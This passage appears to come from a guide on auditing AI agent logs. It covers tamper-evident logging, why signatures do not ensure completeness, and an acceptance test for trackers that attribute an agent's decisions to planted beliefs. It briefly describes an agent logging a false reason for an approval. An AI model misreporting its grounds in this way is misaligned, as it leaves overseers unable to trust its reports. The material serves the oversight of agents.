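Vendors may offer a signed or "tamper-proof" log as evidence that the record is sound. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes four levels of protection and finds that only two of the approaches it surveys have any cryptographic or tamper-evident protection.

| Protection | Effect |
|---|---|
| None | Somebody can change an entry without detection |
| Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries |
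| Hash chain | Each entry is tied to its neighbours by a computed fingerprint, so a change to one breaks the chain |
| Digital signature | An outsider can verify the entries without relying on the operator's system |

All of this protects entries only after the software has written them. If the software never recorded that b1 was in the prompt, a signed log will preserve that gap. If the agent wrote "approved on registry" when it had used the audit, the signature will protect a false reason. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents one such log and states that it doesn't guarantee completeness.

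Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore treats completeness as a separate question, which an auditor tests by comparing the log with a record that the agent doesn't write. In an invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The mail server recorded a delivery, and the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the approval server has no approval for that email. If the approval server's log is complete, this case disproves the claim. Proving the claim would require matching records for every email.

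The purchasing agent's operator can similarly compare the agent's log with the calendar and the ordering system. If the calendar shows a cancelled inspection and the log contains no decision to cancel it, the log is incomplete. But these systems record only actions, so the operator can't use them to confirm which belief led the agent to cancel the inspection.

Legal compliance doesn't show that a tracker can be trusted either. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic event logging, from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for certain regulated products. But as Zhao points out, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

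### An acceptance test

An operator can measure a tracker's errors directly by testing it on decisions whose grounds are already known:

1. Copy the agent, connect the copy to simulated tools, and write at least 70 varied tasks. In half of them, plant a belief that the agent needs, such as an invented part code that appears nowhere else. In the other half, plant a similar belief that belongs to a different order.
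2. Run each task several times with the planted belief and several times without it. Count the belief as used only if removing it changes the decision. In the other half, confirm that removing it changes nothing.
3. Vary the conditions. Put a reset or a summary between the belief and the decision in some tasks, and have the software insert the belief without a tool call in others. Include some tasks with two copies of the belief, and remove both together when checking whether the agent used it.
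4. Count the used beliefs that the tracker failed to link to the decision, and separately count the unused beliefs that it linked.

Step 2 is necessary because an agent may not use a planted belief. In one of Leong's experiments, the agent received the planted record in every run. It followed the record in all 60 runs that involved meeting follow-ups and in none of the 60 that involved compliance reports.

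A combined accuracy score would hide the difference between false attributions and missed links. With 35 used and 35 unused beliefs in view, a tracker that links all of them makes 35 false attributions and one that links none misses 35 links, but both score 50%. Missed links should usually count for more, as the tests of Tether by Wang and colleagues showed.

A perfect score on a small test leaves room for a substantial error rate. With no errors in *n* independent cases, the upper end of a standard 95% confidence interval is

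3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

This gives a limit of 9.9% for 35 cases and 3.7% for 100, so each half of the test needs at least 35 cases to get below 10%. Running one task 35 times doesn't count as 35 cases. Leong counted 36 scenarios in one experiment, then discovered that a setting had no effect, so there were only 12 different planted texts.

The operator should also record the model's version and repeat the test whenever the version changes. In one of Leong's harmless tests, the false-alarm rate was about 44 times higher on one date than on another. The models' likelihood of finishing the task had changed, but Leong couldn't establish why because neither set of records identified the version the provider had been running.
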